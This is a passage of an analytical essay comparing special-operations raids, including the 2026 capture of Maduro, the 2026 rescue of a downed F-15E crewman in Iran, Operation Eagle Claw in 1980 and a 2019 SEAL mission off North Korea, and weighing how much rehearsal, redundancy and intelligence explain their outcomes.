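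The document makes Padrino look good, and he was still defence minister two weeks after the raid, so there is some reason to doubt it. If it is accurate, part of the Americans' advantage came from a decision they could neither rehearse nor control. More soldiers on duty might not have stopped 150 aircraft, but could have meant more machine guns around the landing zone.

### What the practice bought

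The benefits of rehearsal are easiest to see inside the house. The New York Times reports that the soldiers blew open the door, reached Maduro three minutes later and had him in custody about five minutes after entering. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave a shorter time, saying the troops caught Maduro within four minutes of landing (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). Trump said Maduro reached the steel door of his safe room but could not close it in time.

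Soldiers who had never practised in a copy of the building would probably have been slower, and Maduro might have shut himself in, but this would not necessarily have saved him. The Americans expected to break through the door in under a minute and had brought an FBI negotiator in case he refused to come out. Patrick Sullivan and John Amble of the Modern War Institute at West Point argue that keeping the time on the ground as short as possible was presumably not vital, because the Americans had neutralised the air defences so thoroughly, although every extra minute still added some risk. A minute's delay in Caracas would probably only have prolonged the raid, whereas at Entebbe the hijackers could have killed dozens of hostages in that time.

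The raiders needed the air support more. Venezuela had Russian long-range and medium-range missiles, hundreds of anti-aircraft guns and a large stock of shoulder-fired missiles, any of which could bring down a helicopter. Small Wars Journal's *Operation Absolute Resolve* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Josh Luberisse, notes that the full moon also put the raiders at a disadvantage, and that the bin Laden raid had not required an attack on an entire air defence system.

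*Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, uses satellite images to show that the American strikes cleared a corridor for the helicopters and left many air-defence sites alone. The helicopters seem to have come in from the east behind the mountains and left straight to the north, to avoid flying back over people they had already alerted. A cyber operation cut the power to much of the city, and Radio Santa Fe's *Fuerza Espacial de EE.UU revela las armas utilizadas en Venezuela* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that electronic warfare units of the US Space Force created a "protective bubble" around the raid. The Venezuelans made the raid easier by leaving missile launchers in the open without camouflage.

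The contribution of intelligence is hard to separate from that of rehearsal. The soldiers could practise in a replica of the right building only because the CIA had learned which buildings Maduro used and what they were like. On the night, teams on the ground and in the air also sent the soldiers updates as they moved through the compound. Ellis said the raid was possible only because of a "flawless intelligence picture" built on the CIA's cyber operations. He was praising his own agency, but without a source close to Maduro, Delta could have carried out the assault without error and still not found him.

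*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) quotes two people with knowledge of the operation as saying that the military used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, during the raid as well as in the preparations. Axios could not establish what the model did, and Anthropic would not comment on whether the military had used it in any particular operation.

The air support and the inside source probably mattered most, because the raid could hardly have gone ahead without either. Rehearsal made the assault faster and may have spared the soldiers a siege at the safe-room door. But the Americans had an informer and control of the air as well as months of practice, so the raid is not evidence of how they would have managed with less practice. The rescue in Iran three months later, which American forces prepared in under two days, is a better test of that.

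### A small force with a large one behind it

McRaven's theory concerns the weaker side, but the attackers in Caracas were much stronger overall. The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) reports that the United States had more than 15,000 military personnel and about a dozen ships in the region. *Some Ironies of Absolute Resolve* argues that the US government could attempt the raid only because its military was strong enough, and Venezuela's weak enough, for it to expect success with few losses. If that is the whole explanation, McRaven's theory has no puzzle to solve, because Clausewitz would also have expected the stronger side to win.

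About 200 Americans landed at Fort Tiuna, a base that Trump said thousands of soldiers were guarding. The CSIS analysts note that special forces are light infantry, and that determined troops in armoured vehicles could easily have overrun them. The Americans did the most damage on the base to a vehicle depot that probably belonged to an armoured battalion, the unit best able to counterattack.

One of McRaven's own cases, the Son Tay raid, also had large-scale support, with about twice as many aircraft as ground troops. The Son Tay raiders still had to leave before enemy reinforcements arrived, whereas in Caracas the aircraft attacked the most likely reinforcements directly. The Son Tay planners relied mainly on speed to reduce their area of vulnerability. The Caracas planners had also practised for speed, but they had enough firepower to improve the odds as well, and firepower is not one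 of McRaven's six principles.

The theory therefore fits only part of the raid. It describes the landing well, when a few machine gunners had the advantage over the leading Chinook and its crew had to regain it within moments. It applies much less to the two and a half hours the force spent over land and in the city, which the air campaign is enough to explain.

Even so, this strength did not give the Americans an easy second try. Trump said that the military had a second, larger wave of attacks ready, and that he had assumed it would be necessary. Responsible Statecraft's *The US military is feeling invincible, and that's dangerous* suggests that if the commandos had failed to find Maduro, Trump would have had to choose between walking away and ordering an invasion. More bombing could have badly damaged Venezuela's armed forces, but by then Maduro would have known which of his houses the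 Americans were watching.

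## Iran, April 2026: a rescue prepared in under two days

American commanders could not rehearse their next major raid for months, because nobody needed rescuing until the early hours of 3 April 2026. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran for five weeks. Four American jets were flying over the mountains south of Isfahan to bomb a factory connected with Iran's drones and missiles, according to D'Urso's *New Details About DUDE 44 Shootdown Emerge in First Interview of WSO* (2026). A shoulder-fired missile hit one of them, a two-seat F-15E with the call sign Dude 44. CBS News' *Newly declassified videos show the moments downed Air Force officers were rescued* (2026) reports that both men ejected and landed about five miles apart.

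Rescuers reached the pilot within hours. A force of 21 aircraft flew into Iran in daylight, and A-10 attack planes kept the Iranians away from him until a helicopter picked him up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rescue of DUDE 44* reports that gunfire hit a second helicopter, and that the Iranians damaged an A-10 so badly that its pilot had to eject over Kuwait. The jet's other crew member, a colonel who operated its weapons from the back seat, was still missing.

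### Finding the colonel

The colonel's parachute had partly failed. He hit the ground at more than 70 miles an hour and broke his back, according to *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue that put almost 100 troops* (Slayton, 2026). He still climbed to a 7,000-foot ridge and hid in a crevice. He had a beacon, but aircrews learn to use it sparingly because the enemy can detect it too. The Irish Times' *'We got him'*, a syndicated New York Times account, reports that about 14 hours passed before the Americans located it.

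They then had to make sure that the Iranians had not found the beacon and set a trap. *Everything We Now Know About The Operation To Rescue The F-15E WSO* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) cites a CBS report that the rescuers asked the colonel a question about his father that only he could answer. Trump described a camera 40 miles away that was trained on a shape on the mountain for 45 minutes until it stood up. By Saturday morning, 4 April, the CIA had confirmed that the colonel was alive and where he was hiding. The planners, unlike those of the Son Tay raid, had therefore checked the main premise of their plan before anyone took off.

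Meanwhile, the CIA spread word inside Iran that the Americans had already found him and were driving him out of the country. American aircraft also flew over other places to draw the searchers away. Trump said the second rescue involved 155 aircraft, including 64 fighters and 48 refuelling tankers, and that the Iranians had seven locations to worry about. American officials say the deception caused confusion, but one search party still gathered at the foot of the colonel's mountain.

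### No sign of a run-through

The rescue force set out after dark on Saturday, about a day after the first fix on the beacon and perhaps twelve hours after the CIA confirmed it. Liptak's CNN account, *Inside the mission to recover a downed American airman*, describes planners "rushing to piece together the operation".

They worked out at least four ways of reaching him. According to the CBS report, Hegseth chose planes because the Iranians seemed to expect helicopters, and because low cloud would have made a long helicopter flight harder. Two MC-130s, special operations versions of the Hercules that the Israelis had flown to Entebbe, would land on farmland ten miles from the colonel. The troops would unload small helicopters called Little Birds in pieces and assemble them in about 15 minutes. The flight to the ridge would take seven minutes each way, so the plan needed about half an hour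 between landing and leaving, plus the time on the mountain.

None of Liptak, The Irish Times and the Reuters report *How a perilous US rescue mission in Iran nearly went off course* (Stewart, Ali and Pamuk, 2026) mentions a run-through of this plan. The force almost certainly had no full-dress rehearsal, but it may have had something smaller, such as an hour spent talking through the plan over a map, which might not have seemed worth mentioning to a reporter. The troops had time to study photographs, agree on the order of events and perhaps practise unloading a helicopter, but not to build a copy of the ridge or the farm and practise on it, as the Caracas raiders had done with Maduro's house.

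Some of the preparation may have predated the emergency. The Irish Times reports that special operations forces had already developed the airstrip for possible rescues or other contingencies. CBS reports that planners compared two landing zones, 17 and 10 miles from the colonel, and chose the closer. Both accounts could be true if the planners were choosing between sites surveyed earlier.

Most of the separate steps were familiar. The 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, which had also flown the helicopters into Caracas, trains to unload Little Birds from MC-130s and have them flying within minutes, according to the aviation news site The Aviationist (2026). American forces also regularly practise setting up airstrips where helicopters can refuel and rearm. *The U.S. military set up an improvised airfield deep inside Iran* (Ma, 2026) describes marines doing so in California two days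 before the F-15E came down. In 2023, an MC-130J took off from a highway during an exercise that simulated a similar rescue (The Aviationist, *New Details Emerge About Rescue Mission Deep Inside Iran*, 2026). *Trump provides details behind the dramatic rescue of an American airman trapped* (Myre, 2026) traces these skills to the overhaul of special operations after the failed 1980 attempt to free American hostages in Iran.

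The colonel had also trained for this. He moved away from the crash site, climbed and limited his signals, as aircrews learn to do. Caine thought that the downed airman's will contributed more than anything else to a successful rescue. The colonel's training partly served the same purpose as a raiding force's rehearsal, because he made himself hard for the Iranians to find and possible for the Americans to reach.

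### Stuck in the sand

Commandos led by members of SEAL Team Six reached the colonel while American and Israeli planes bombed the surrounding area. The Irish Times reports that the commandos fired to keep Iranians away but never fought any at close quarters. However, an earlier New York Times report, quoted by The Aviationist, described a firefight. A helicopter took the colonel to the airstrip, where the two MC-130s were to fly everyone to Kuwait.

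Bryan Stern, who runs a private rescue organisation, says in Fox News' *Bryan Stern goes inside US campaign to rescue airman in Iran* that getting home is often harder than reaching the person. At the airstrip, neither transport plane could take off. A US official told Stewart and colleagues that the planes had suffered a mechanical failure. Military officials told The New York Times that the nose gear of at least one, and possibly both, had got stuck in the sandy ground. Iran's army claimed that it had hit one of the planes with a shoulder-fired missile before an American air strike killed four of its officers, but produced no evidence of the hit. Trump's account of heavy planes bogged down in wet sand fits what the military officials told the Times.

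About 100 special operations troops were now stranded in Iran with an injured man. When they failed to free the wheels, their commanders ordered three smaller planes to fly in and take the force out in stages. Stewart and colleagues report that the troops waited for "a couple of tense hours", several times as long as the assembly and helicopter flights should have taken. The three planes left one after another as the sun rose on Sunday 5 April, with the colonel aboard the first. Caine said that the colonel was back in friendly territory more than 50 hours after the operation began.

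The replacements were light turboprops that could use small airfields. Altman and Newdick identified them as almost certainly C-295Ws, and Demerly (2026) reports in *New DUDE 44 Rescue Footage Reveals More About Aircraft Used in Iran* that footage declassified in September shows one. These planes could carry the people but not the Little Birds, so the Americans destroyed four of the helicopters along with both MC-130s. No American died in either rescue.

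### Had anyone planned for this?

Trump told reporters that the planners had feared the planes would be too heavy to leave the wet sand and that they had a contingency plan, according to a transcript of the briefing, Senate Democrats' *President Trump holds a press conference at the White House* (2026).

The official who spoke to Stewart and colleagues called the failed take-off the "holy shit" moment and credited quick decisions with saving the operation. Trump had reason to make the trouble look foreseen, and the official to praise the commanders' quick thinking. Both may be partly right, since a planner can name a fallback without expecting to need it.

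If the replacement planes came from Kuwait and arrived within about two hours, their crews had probably been standing by. Kuwait, where the MC-130s were supposed to go, is about 300 miles from the airstrip, roughly an hour's flight for a light turboprop. That would mean the escape had been prepared in advance, although the commanders still had to decide when to stop digging and send for the planes. McRaven had kept spare helicopters inside Pakistan during the Abbottabad raid, but the spare planes for this rescue had to come from outside Iran.

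The second MC-130 could have helped if the first had broken down, but it offered little protection against the danger from the sand because it was just as heavy and had to use the same ground. The C-295Ws could get the force out because they were a different kind of aircraft.

### How far skill replaced practice

Ma quotes Gregory Brew, an analyst at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, who commented on the operation the day it ended. Brew suggested that the loss of four to seven aircraft might show that such missions were too risky to contemplate, or that the administration might take the rescue as proof that they were feasible. He was thinking of a possible ground war in Iran, but the same facts also support opposite views about preparation.

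On the favourable view, skilled troops with spare aircraft and quick commanders did not need a mock-up. The pilot's rescue also supports this view, because the crews launched within hours and had even less time to practise. They were doing the job they had trained for, in a place they had not seen. Goren, the last-minute replacement at Entebbe, was following men who had rehearsed, but it seems nobody had rehearsed the whole plan in Iran, so the case for general skill is stronger there.

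The less favourable view is that the force was lucky. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Trump conceded luck had helped and said that "hundreds of people could have been killed". He also said that some military officers had preferred not to attempt the rescue. In DefenseScoop (2026), he describes the risk as 100 dead "as opposed to one or two". On those numbers, and counting only lives, the rescue made sense only if the chance of losing the whole force was below one or two per cent. The commanders could reasonably accept a higher risk because they also wanted to stop Iran from taking a hostage and to show other aircrews that someone would come for them. But a plan that left 100 people waiting for a second set of planes may still have been too risky.

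The margin was also thin because of the time of day. American intelligence indicated that the Iranian searchers lacked good night-vision equipment, but the last planes left at sunrise. On Friday, in daylight, the Iranians had hit helicopters and an A-10. Replacements arriving two hours later would have had to land and take off in full daylight, close to two wrecked or stranded transports that were hard to hide. Local people also helped; American officials described the area as strongly opposed to the Iranian government.

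The stranding is weaker evidence for the value of rehearsal than it looks, though. Practice on another airstrip would have exposed the problem only if the ground there was as soft and wet, and the planes as heavy. The highway in the 2023 exercise could not have exposed it, just as the chain-link fence in the Abbottabad mock-up hid the danger of the wall. To find out whether the farm would hold an MC-130, the Americans needed someone to test the soil shortly before the landing.

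The rescue is good evidence that a force can combine familiar tasks into a new plan within a day or two, but much weaker evidence that the same force could have stormed an unfamiliar house without practice. The colonel was outdoors, alone and in contact with his rescuers, and aircraft bombed anyone who came close. The commandos did not have to learn the layout of a building, and no guard stood beside the colonel as the hijackers had stood beside the hostages at Entebbe.

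The Pentagon does not appear to have published a review of the operation. Slayton called the colonel's September interview, which also included remarks by Caine, the first real update in nearly six months. A review could show whether the troops practised any part of the plan together, who had examined the airstrip, and whether the C-295W crews were already waiting when the MC-130s landed.

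## Two raids that failed: Iran in 1980 and North Korea in 2019

American transport planes had landed in the Iranian desert on a rescue mission once before, in April 1980. That mission, Operation Eagle Claw, was an attempt to free the 53 Americans still held captive after Iranian radicals seized the American embassy in Tehran the previous November. The rescuers got no closer to Tehran than a refuelling site about 200 miles away, where eight of them died in an accident.

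The fullest public account of the Iran raid is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report after Admiral James Holloway, who led the group of six officers that wrote it. The group included Leroy Manor, who had commanded the Son Tay raid. It could interview anyone in the Department of Defense, but its job was to improve future missions, not to assign blame.

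### A rescue spread over two nights

Tehran lies hundreds of miles inland. Colonel Charles Beckwith, whose newly formed Delta Force would storm the embassy, ruled out parachutes, so the planners had to use helicopters. They chose the Navy's RH-53D minesweeper, which could carry a heavy load a long way and fit inside an aircraft carrier. It still could not reach Tehran without refuelling.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One* (1999) describes the plan. On the first night, six C-130s would carry 132 men and the helicopters' fuel from an island off Oman to a patch of desert code-named Desert One. Eight helicopters would fly there from the carrier *Nimitz*, refuel, take the troops to a hideout 50 miles from Tehran and hide nearby. On the second night, agents would supply vehicles to drive Delta Force to the embassy, while a smaller team would go to the Foreign Ministry to free three hostages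 held there. A company of Rangers would seize an abandoned air base, and the helicopters would pick everyone up and fly them to it. Larger planes would then take them to Egypt.

The plan involved 44 aircraft at six locations, and the force would have to stay hidden in Iran for a whole day, whereas the Israelis at Entebbe had needed only one night. A Department of War retrospective describes the Iran mission as dependent "on everything going according to plan".

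### Five months of training in pieces

The helicopter crews trained at Yuma, Arizona, Delta Force in the woods of North Carolina, other soldiers in Europe, and the Air Force crews in Florida and on Guam. Major General James Vaught, the task force commander, supervised their joint training from the Pentagon.

Parts of the force first practised together on 18 and 19 December. The helicopter pilots had so much trouble navigating at night that the task force replaced nine of them. Exercises in January, February and March went better, and after the last one the commanders believed they could carry out the rescue. By then every segment of the plan had been practised by at least some of the people involved, but the whole force had never rehearsed the final version together.

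The closest thing to a rehearsal of Desert One took place on 13 and 14 April, with four helicopters and either one or two C-130s (the Joint Chiefs of Staff report gives both numbers). On the night of the mission, four C-130s and six helicopters had their engines running at Desert One at the same time. The crews also missed chances to learn from the exercises they did share, because some C-130 crews, unlike the Son Tay crews, flew straight home afterwards and sent in their comments.

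Secrecy was one reason for training this way. Another was that President Carter might order a rescue at any moment, so the crews went through overlapping programmes of two or three weeks each. New intelligence also kept changing the plan. Nobody independent of the planners examined it in detail before it reached the Joint Chiefs, and Holloway's group found no sign that anyone had issued a final written version.

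### Eight helicopters, then five

The helicopters left *Nimitz* on the evening of 24 April for a flight of nearly 600 nautical miles. At least six had to be in working order at Desert One for the mission to continue.

About two hours into the flight, a warning light in helicopter 6 indicated that a rotor blade might be cracked. The crew landed, checked the blade's own indicator and abandoned the aircraft, and helicopter 8 picked them up. Cracked blades had caused three crashes in related models, but no RH-53D blade had cracked in more than 38,000 hours of flying. The manufacturer had calculated that a cracked blade would last about 27 hours at 120 knots. The crew knew none of this. The same warning had interrupted a training flight, but the task force had not investigated what it meant for this model and told the pilots.

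An hour later the formation flew into a cloud of suspended dust, and then into a second, thicker one. The pilots were flying at about 200 feet and navigating mainly by sight, through early night-vision goggles. The task force's weather team knew about this kind of dust, and the plan's weather annex listed how often it occurred by place and month. The weather officers had no direct contact with the pilots. An intelligence officer passed on their information, but the pilots said nobody had warned them about dust.

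Helicopter 5 lost several of its flight instruments in the second cloud, and its pilot turned back when he was 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One. He later told Holloway's group that he would probably have gone on if he had known the weather was clear ahead. The crew of the leading C-130 knew this, but the information never reached him.

The other six helicopters arrived between 50 and 85 minutes late. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Colonel James Kyle, the commander at Desert One, discovered months later that someone had miscalculated the flight time by 55 minutes. Helicopter 2 had a failed hydraulic pump that the crew could not repair there, which left five working helicopters. Beckwith refused to go on with fewer men, and Carter accepted his recommendation to abort.

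Desert One lay across a road, so the troops had meanwhile stopped a bus with 44 people aboard and set fire to a fuel truck. Telephone transcripts in the State Department's *Editorial Note* about that night record Carter asking General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, why they had chosen a site beside a highway. Jones replied that it was only a "little road" and that they had found nowhere else to land.

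Nobody had rehearsed getting everyone out of Desert One after an abort. One helicopter had to move to let another refuel, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, or to let a C-130 leave, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It had a flat nose wheel and could not taxi, so the pilot lifted off. The rotor threw up a blinding cloud of dust, and the helicopter slid into a C-130 with troops aboard. Both aircraft caught fire. The survivors left in the remaining C-130s and abandoned the other helicopters.

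For part of the night, Jones was also trying to find a missing helicopter crew. They were almost certainly the men from helicopter 6, whom helicopter 8 had already brought to Desert One.

### What the missing rehearsal would have changed

Holloway's group thought the plan was feasible and the decision to launch it justified. It attributed the abort to more helicopter failures than expected and poor visibility on the route. It also concluded that neither any single change nor all its suggestions together could have guaranteed success.

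The group did want a full-dress rehearsal. At Desert One, some helicopter pilots did not recognise the people giving them orders, and had to ask who they were before leaving their aircraft. Kyle had no marked command post, no staff and no runners, and the engines were so loud that people could hardly talk. A rehearsal with all the aircraft would probably have exposed these problems. But the group judged that better command at Desert One would not have saved the mission, because too few helicopters arrived fit to continue.

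The missing rehearsal therefore did not cause the abort, but it may have contributed to the deaths. Crews who had practised on a crowded, dusty site in the dark might have found a safer way to move the aircraft, though only if someone had thought to rehearse a withdrawal as well as the plan. A joint run over the true distances might also have revealed the error in the flight time.

The group found secrecy the hardest issue to judge. Vaught's planners had argued that surprise required complete secrecy, and that without surprise the captors could kill or move the hostages. They kept the mission secret until the last C-130 had left Iran. The group was reluctant to call their standards too strict, but it thought the planners could have followed most of its suggestions without much extra risk of a leak.

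Some of its suggestions were riskier for secrecy than others. Bringing the whole force together in one desert would have given outsiders more to notice, which is the conflict McRaven describes between security and repetition. Letting a weather officer talk to the pilots would have meant sending only one more person to the training site. The task force had lost information by hiding things from its own members, even where this did little to keep the secret from Iran.

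*Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff* was much harsher. Odom had read the full classified report, and told Carter's national security adviser that its authors had hedged their judgements to avoid openly blaming anyone. He thought the evidence justified forced resignations "at a very high level". He also accepted some blame for expressing confidence in the mission after seeing too little of the rehearsals.

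### How many helicopters?

The planners first estimated that they needed four helicopters, then six, seven, and eight, as the rescue force grew and warmer weather reduced the load each one could lift. Beckwith had asked for ten. The Navy told him the hangar deck could hold only eight, but Holloway's group found that *Nimitz* had room for a few more. The group thought a planner free of other constraints would have asked for at least ten, and as many as twelve based on peacetime reliability.

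NATO's *Applied Probability and Simulation to Understand Risk in Operation Eagle Claw* (2012) uses the decision to teach military planners about risk. It assumes that each helicopter has a 75 per cent chance of completing the mission. On average, six of the eight would then succeed, which is exactly the number required, but often fewer would.

If each helicopter's chance is *p* and one failure has no effect on the chance of another, the chance that exactly *k* out of *n* arrive fit is

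C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* helicopters from *n*. With eight helicopters at 75 per cent, the chance is 31 per cent for exactly six, 27 per cent for seven and 10 per cent for all eight. The chance of at least six is the sum, about 68 per cent. Ten helicopters would raise it to 92 per cent.

Sam Savage, who campaigns for better use of probability in planning, claims that the planners sent eight helicopters because 75 per cent of eight is six. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report describes a more careful process, in which the planners consulted experienced helicopter pilots and analysed 18 months of data from the whole RH-53D fleet. The data seemed to show that the risk with eight was acceptable. If each helicopter had a 90 per cent chance of completing the flight, the planners were right, because there was a 96 per cent chance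 that at least six of the eight would complete it.

If each helicopter had a 75 per cent chance of arriving fit, five or fewer of the eight would arrive fit about one time in three. At 90 per cent, that would happen about one time in 26. The loss of three helicopters is therefore some evidence for the lower figure, but it doesn't settle which was closer, because it was only one night and the dust makes even that comparison doubtful.

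### When one cause affects every helicopter

The calculation assumes that the helicopters fail independently, meaning that the loss of one doesn't change the odds of losing another. This is reasonable for a leaking hydraulic pipe, but not for dust, which affects every helicopter on the route at once.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the air is clear on three nights out of four, and each helicopter then has a 90 per cent chance of arriving in working order. On the fourth night there is dust, and the chance falls to 30 per cent. Each helicopter's average chance is still 75 per cent, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

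| Helicopters launched | Chance of at least six if failures are independent | Chance of at least six if dust is a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 72% |
| 10 | 92% | 76% |
| 12 | 99% | 78% |

If dust is a shared cause of helicopter failures, a mission with eight helicopters has a 28 per cent chance of failing, slightly lower than the 32 per cent if failures are independent, because most nights are clear. But adding four more helicopters then reduces the chance of failure only to 22 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if failures are independent. The extra helicopters add little because eight would nearly always be enough on a clear night, and even twelve would usually be too few on a dusty one.

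The helicopter losses had both separate and shared causes. Helicopters 6 and 2 had unrelated mechanical faults, although all the crews lacked the same information about the blade warning. Helicopter 5 turned back because its instruments failed in the dust; in clear air it would have reached Desert One. One more working helicopter would have met the minimum despite the dust, so Beckwith's ten might well have been enough. But the dust also delayed the whole formation, and extra helicopters would have been just as late. Holloway's group thought the delay alone could have justified an abort, because it might not have left enough darkness to reach the hideout.

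Guarding against a shared cause of failure usually requires a different kind of safeguard rather than more of the same equipment. The reserve helicopters in the 2011 raid were a larger type and waited well away from the compound. In 1980, a C-130 could have flown the route first and reported the dust while Carter could still postpone the mission. C-130s could also have led the helicopters, since they carried navigators and sensors that the helicopters lacked. Holloway's group believed this would most likely have brought helicopter 5 to Desert One. The planners had expected clear weather and thought the difference in speed between the two aircraft would complicate the flight. The Son Tay crews had solved the same problem in rehearsal. Odom called the failure to use C-130s as guides "wholly inexcusable".

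Holloway also said the planners should have considered flying on instruments, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The helicopter crews had trained to navigate in clear air and were supposed to abort in bad weather. But nobody had defined how bad the visibility had to be, and most of the crews kept going.

### Could five have been enough?

Several of the men involved disputed the decision to abort. In a book on the mission, Kyle rejected the Holloway report and blamed the helicopter crews for staying in the dust, not using the radio and abandoning aircraft that could still fly. He argued that the force always had at least seven flyable helicopters but lacked "the guts to try". Lieutenant Colonel Edward Seiffert, who led the helicopters, had refused to take helicopter 2 any further because it had only one working hydraulic system. He thought that with a heavy load in warm air, the controls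 might lock and kill the crew and the commandos on board.

Seiffert's decision is easier to defend than Kyle allows. Kyle's criticism of helicopter 6's crew is stronger, given the fleet's record, but he judged them by information they did not have. Beckwith also blamed the pilots at first. He later told the Senate that the task force had "found bits and pieces, people and equipment" and brought them together only occasionally.

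Charles Pitman, a Marine officer who had supervised the helicopter training, says in interviews reported in IDGA's *Was the Iranian Rescue Operation a Missed Opportunity?* that the mission needed only five helicopters, not six, and that the force had successfully rehearsed it with five. The planning record partly supports him. In January, the planners had required six at Desert One so that five would reach the hideout, which implies the sixth was a spare. But the rescue force had grown since then, and Beckwith said going with five would have meant leaving behind twenty men he needed.

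Even if five helicopters could have carried everyone, losing one more would have left too few. If each helicopter had a 95 per cent chance of completing the rest of the mission, and failures were independent, the chance of finishing with at least five would be 97 per cent starting with six, but only 77 per cent starting with five. The next failure might also have come in Tehran, with the hostages out of the embassy and no way to carry them all. Carter said everyone involved in the detailed planning had agreed beforehand that with fewer than six the rescue would be "very doubtful of success", according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project.

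Secrecy affected this decision too. The day before the mission, Beckwith received a report that the hostages were all in one embassy building. His plan allowed for searching up to six, so he could perhaps have taken fewer men, but he did not trust the report enough to do that because nobody had told him how good its source was.

### A boat off North Korea

In early 2019, members of SEAL Team Six tried to plant a listening device on the coast of North Korea. President Trump was preparing to meet the country's leader, Kim Jong-un, in Hanoi that February, and the device was meant to intercept Kim's messages. The New York Times revealed the mission in September 2025.

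The SEALs had practised for months, according to AFP's *US Navy SEALs botched secret 2019 mission in North Korea* (2025), which summarises the Times account. Task & Purpose's *SEAL Team 6 infiltrated North Korea in a mission gone wrong* describes a plan that included a submarine to carry the team close to the coast, and ships and aircraft with more special operations troops in reserve. But North Korean security ruled out drones or aircraft overhead, so nobody could watch the landing place and warn the team about what was there.

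The SEALs approached in two mini-submarines that left them exposed to near-freezing water for hours. One overshot its spot and had to turn around. The submarines stopped about 100 yards from shore, and the SEALs swam in, looking above the surface from time to time. They thought they were alone, but a small boat was nearby.

The boat moved towards the mini-submarines. The people in it had flashlights, and one of them jumped into the water. The senior enlisted SEAL concluded that someone had discovered the team, so he opened fire, and the others did the same. They killed everyone in the boat. The SEALs found no guns or uniforms, and the dead appeared to be civilians diving for shellfish. The SEALs punctured the bodies' lungs so that they would sink, then escaped unharmed without planting the device.

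The submarine's turn in shallow water after the overshoot may have attracted the boat's crew. But they might equally have come over for another reason, and nobody on board survived to explain why.

Neither government has acknowledged the mission, and the Defense Department declined to comment to Task & Purpose. The details come from the Times's interviews with two dozen people, and the newspaper withheld some of them for security reasons. AFP and Task & Purpose repeat the Times's account without confirming it independently. Task & Purpose reports three deaths, while AFP writes of "two or three bodies". Military reviews reportedly found the killings justified, but the results are classified. President Biden's administration ordered another investigation in 2021 and briefed key members of Congress on the findings.

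If the account is accurate, the SEALs had to decide within moments, in the dark, whether the people in the boat were guards. Guards could have called for help and trapped the team, whereas shellfish divers might have gone away if the SEALs had kept still. Practice could have made the men better at hiding, shooting or withdrawing, but they still would not have known who was in the boat. The Israelis at Entebbe had faced a similar difficulty when the sentry raised his rifle.

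### Two different gaps in preparation

The full Eagle Claw force never rehearsed together, and it had too few helicopters to absorb its losses. The SEALs sent to North Korea were better prepared on both counts, with months of practice and a large reserve, but they had to abandon the mission after encountering one small boat.

The planners of Eagle Claw had prepared better for encounters with civilians. They knew a road crossed Desert One and expected someone to drive past, so they sent a team to block it and planned how to hold anyone it stopped. The bus and the fuel truck increased the risk of discovery but did not end the mission. Neither AFP nor Task & Purpose mentions a prepared response to civilians on the water. If the SEALs had practised one, such as withdrawing quietly at the first sight of a boat, the divers might have lived, although the team would probably still have left without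 planting the device.

More rehearsal of the same plan would have done little about the immediate cause of either abort. The Eagle Claw crews had practised long flights in clear air, and more such flights would not have prepared them for dust. A forecaster knew about the risk of dust in 1980, and the task force could have acted on his warning if he had been able to speak to the pilots. In North Korea, a warning could only have come on the night, from someone watching the water.

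The failures also differed in how public they were. Carter announced the failed Iran raid on television the next day, while burned-out aircraft still lay in the desert. The mission in North Korea stayed out of the news for more than six years, and it is not clear whether North Korea ever learned what had happened to the people in the boat.

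## How much rehearsal, simplicity and redundancy explain

The amount of practice varied widely across the seven raids described so far, and those with the most did not always do best.

| Raid | Preparation | Practice of this plan | What the plan got wrong | What saved or sank it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son Tay, 1970 | About ten weeks of training | About 170 exercises, a few of them complete | The prisoners had left; one helicopter landed at the wrong compound | A prepared alternative made up for the missing group, but nothing could make up for empty cells | The raiders came home without a prisoner |
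| Entebbe, 1976 | Under two days after the order | About a day, with one full exercise | The disguise failed at a sentry; the assault stopped short of the door | Men went round the hold-up, and the hijackers reacted slowly | 102 of 106 hostages survived |
| Iran, 1980 | Five months | In parts; the whole force never practised together | Dust on the route; three of eight helicopters dropped out | Too few spare helicopters | Abort; eight men died while leaving |
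| Abbottabad, 2011 | Up to three weeks of practice | Full-size mock-ups, a few complete runs | A helicopter could not hover beside the real walls | A controlled crash, skill at breaking in, a spare Chinook | The SEALs killed bin Laden |
| North Korea, 2019 | Months | Months, with few details public | A small boat near the landing place | Nobody could watch the water from above | The SEALs killed civilians and left without planting the device |
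| Caracas, 2026 | Months | Full-size replica of the house | Machine guns survived the bombing | A wounded pilot held his position; American aircraft controlled the sky | Capture of Maduro |
| Iran, 2026 | Under two days | No known run-through | Neither transport plane could take off | Three lighter planes | Rescue of the airman |

Practice alone cannot explain why some of the seven raids worked and others did not. Teams practiced for months before both the capture of Maduro and the shooting off North Korea. The 2026 rescue in Iran worked with little or no rehearsal, while the Son Tay raid, which has the longest record of practice, freed nobody. Something went badly wrong in all seven raids, including the one Hegseth called flawless. Practice may still have improved the odds each time, because seven raids are far too few to reveal a moderate effect.

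### What practice changes

Practice makes a force faster, which matters most when the enemy could use a delay to do great harm, as the hijackers could at Entebbe. It also exposes faults in a plan, as when the Son Tay crews found that their aircraft could not easily fly together. But finding a fault helps only if the commanders act on it. The British held one dress rehearsal before Saint-Nazaire, and The Objective Standard reports that it revealed how difficult the plan was. The raid involved 611 men, three destroyers, sixteen motor launches and a submarine, and most of the commandos had not met until the final weeks of training. The British went ahead, and the Germans killed or captured many of the raiders.

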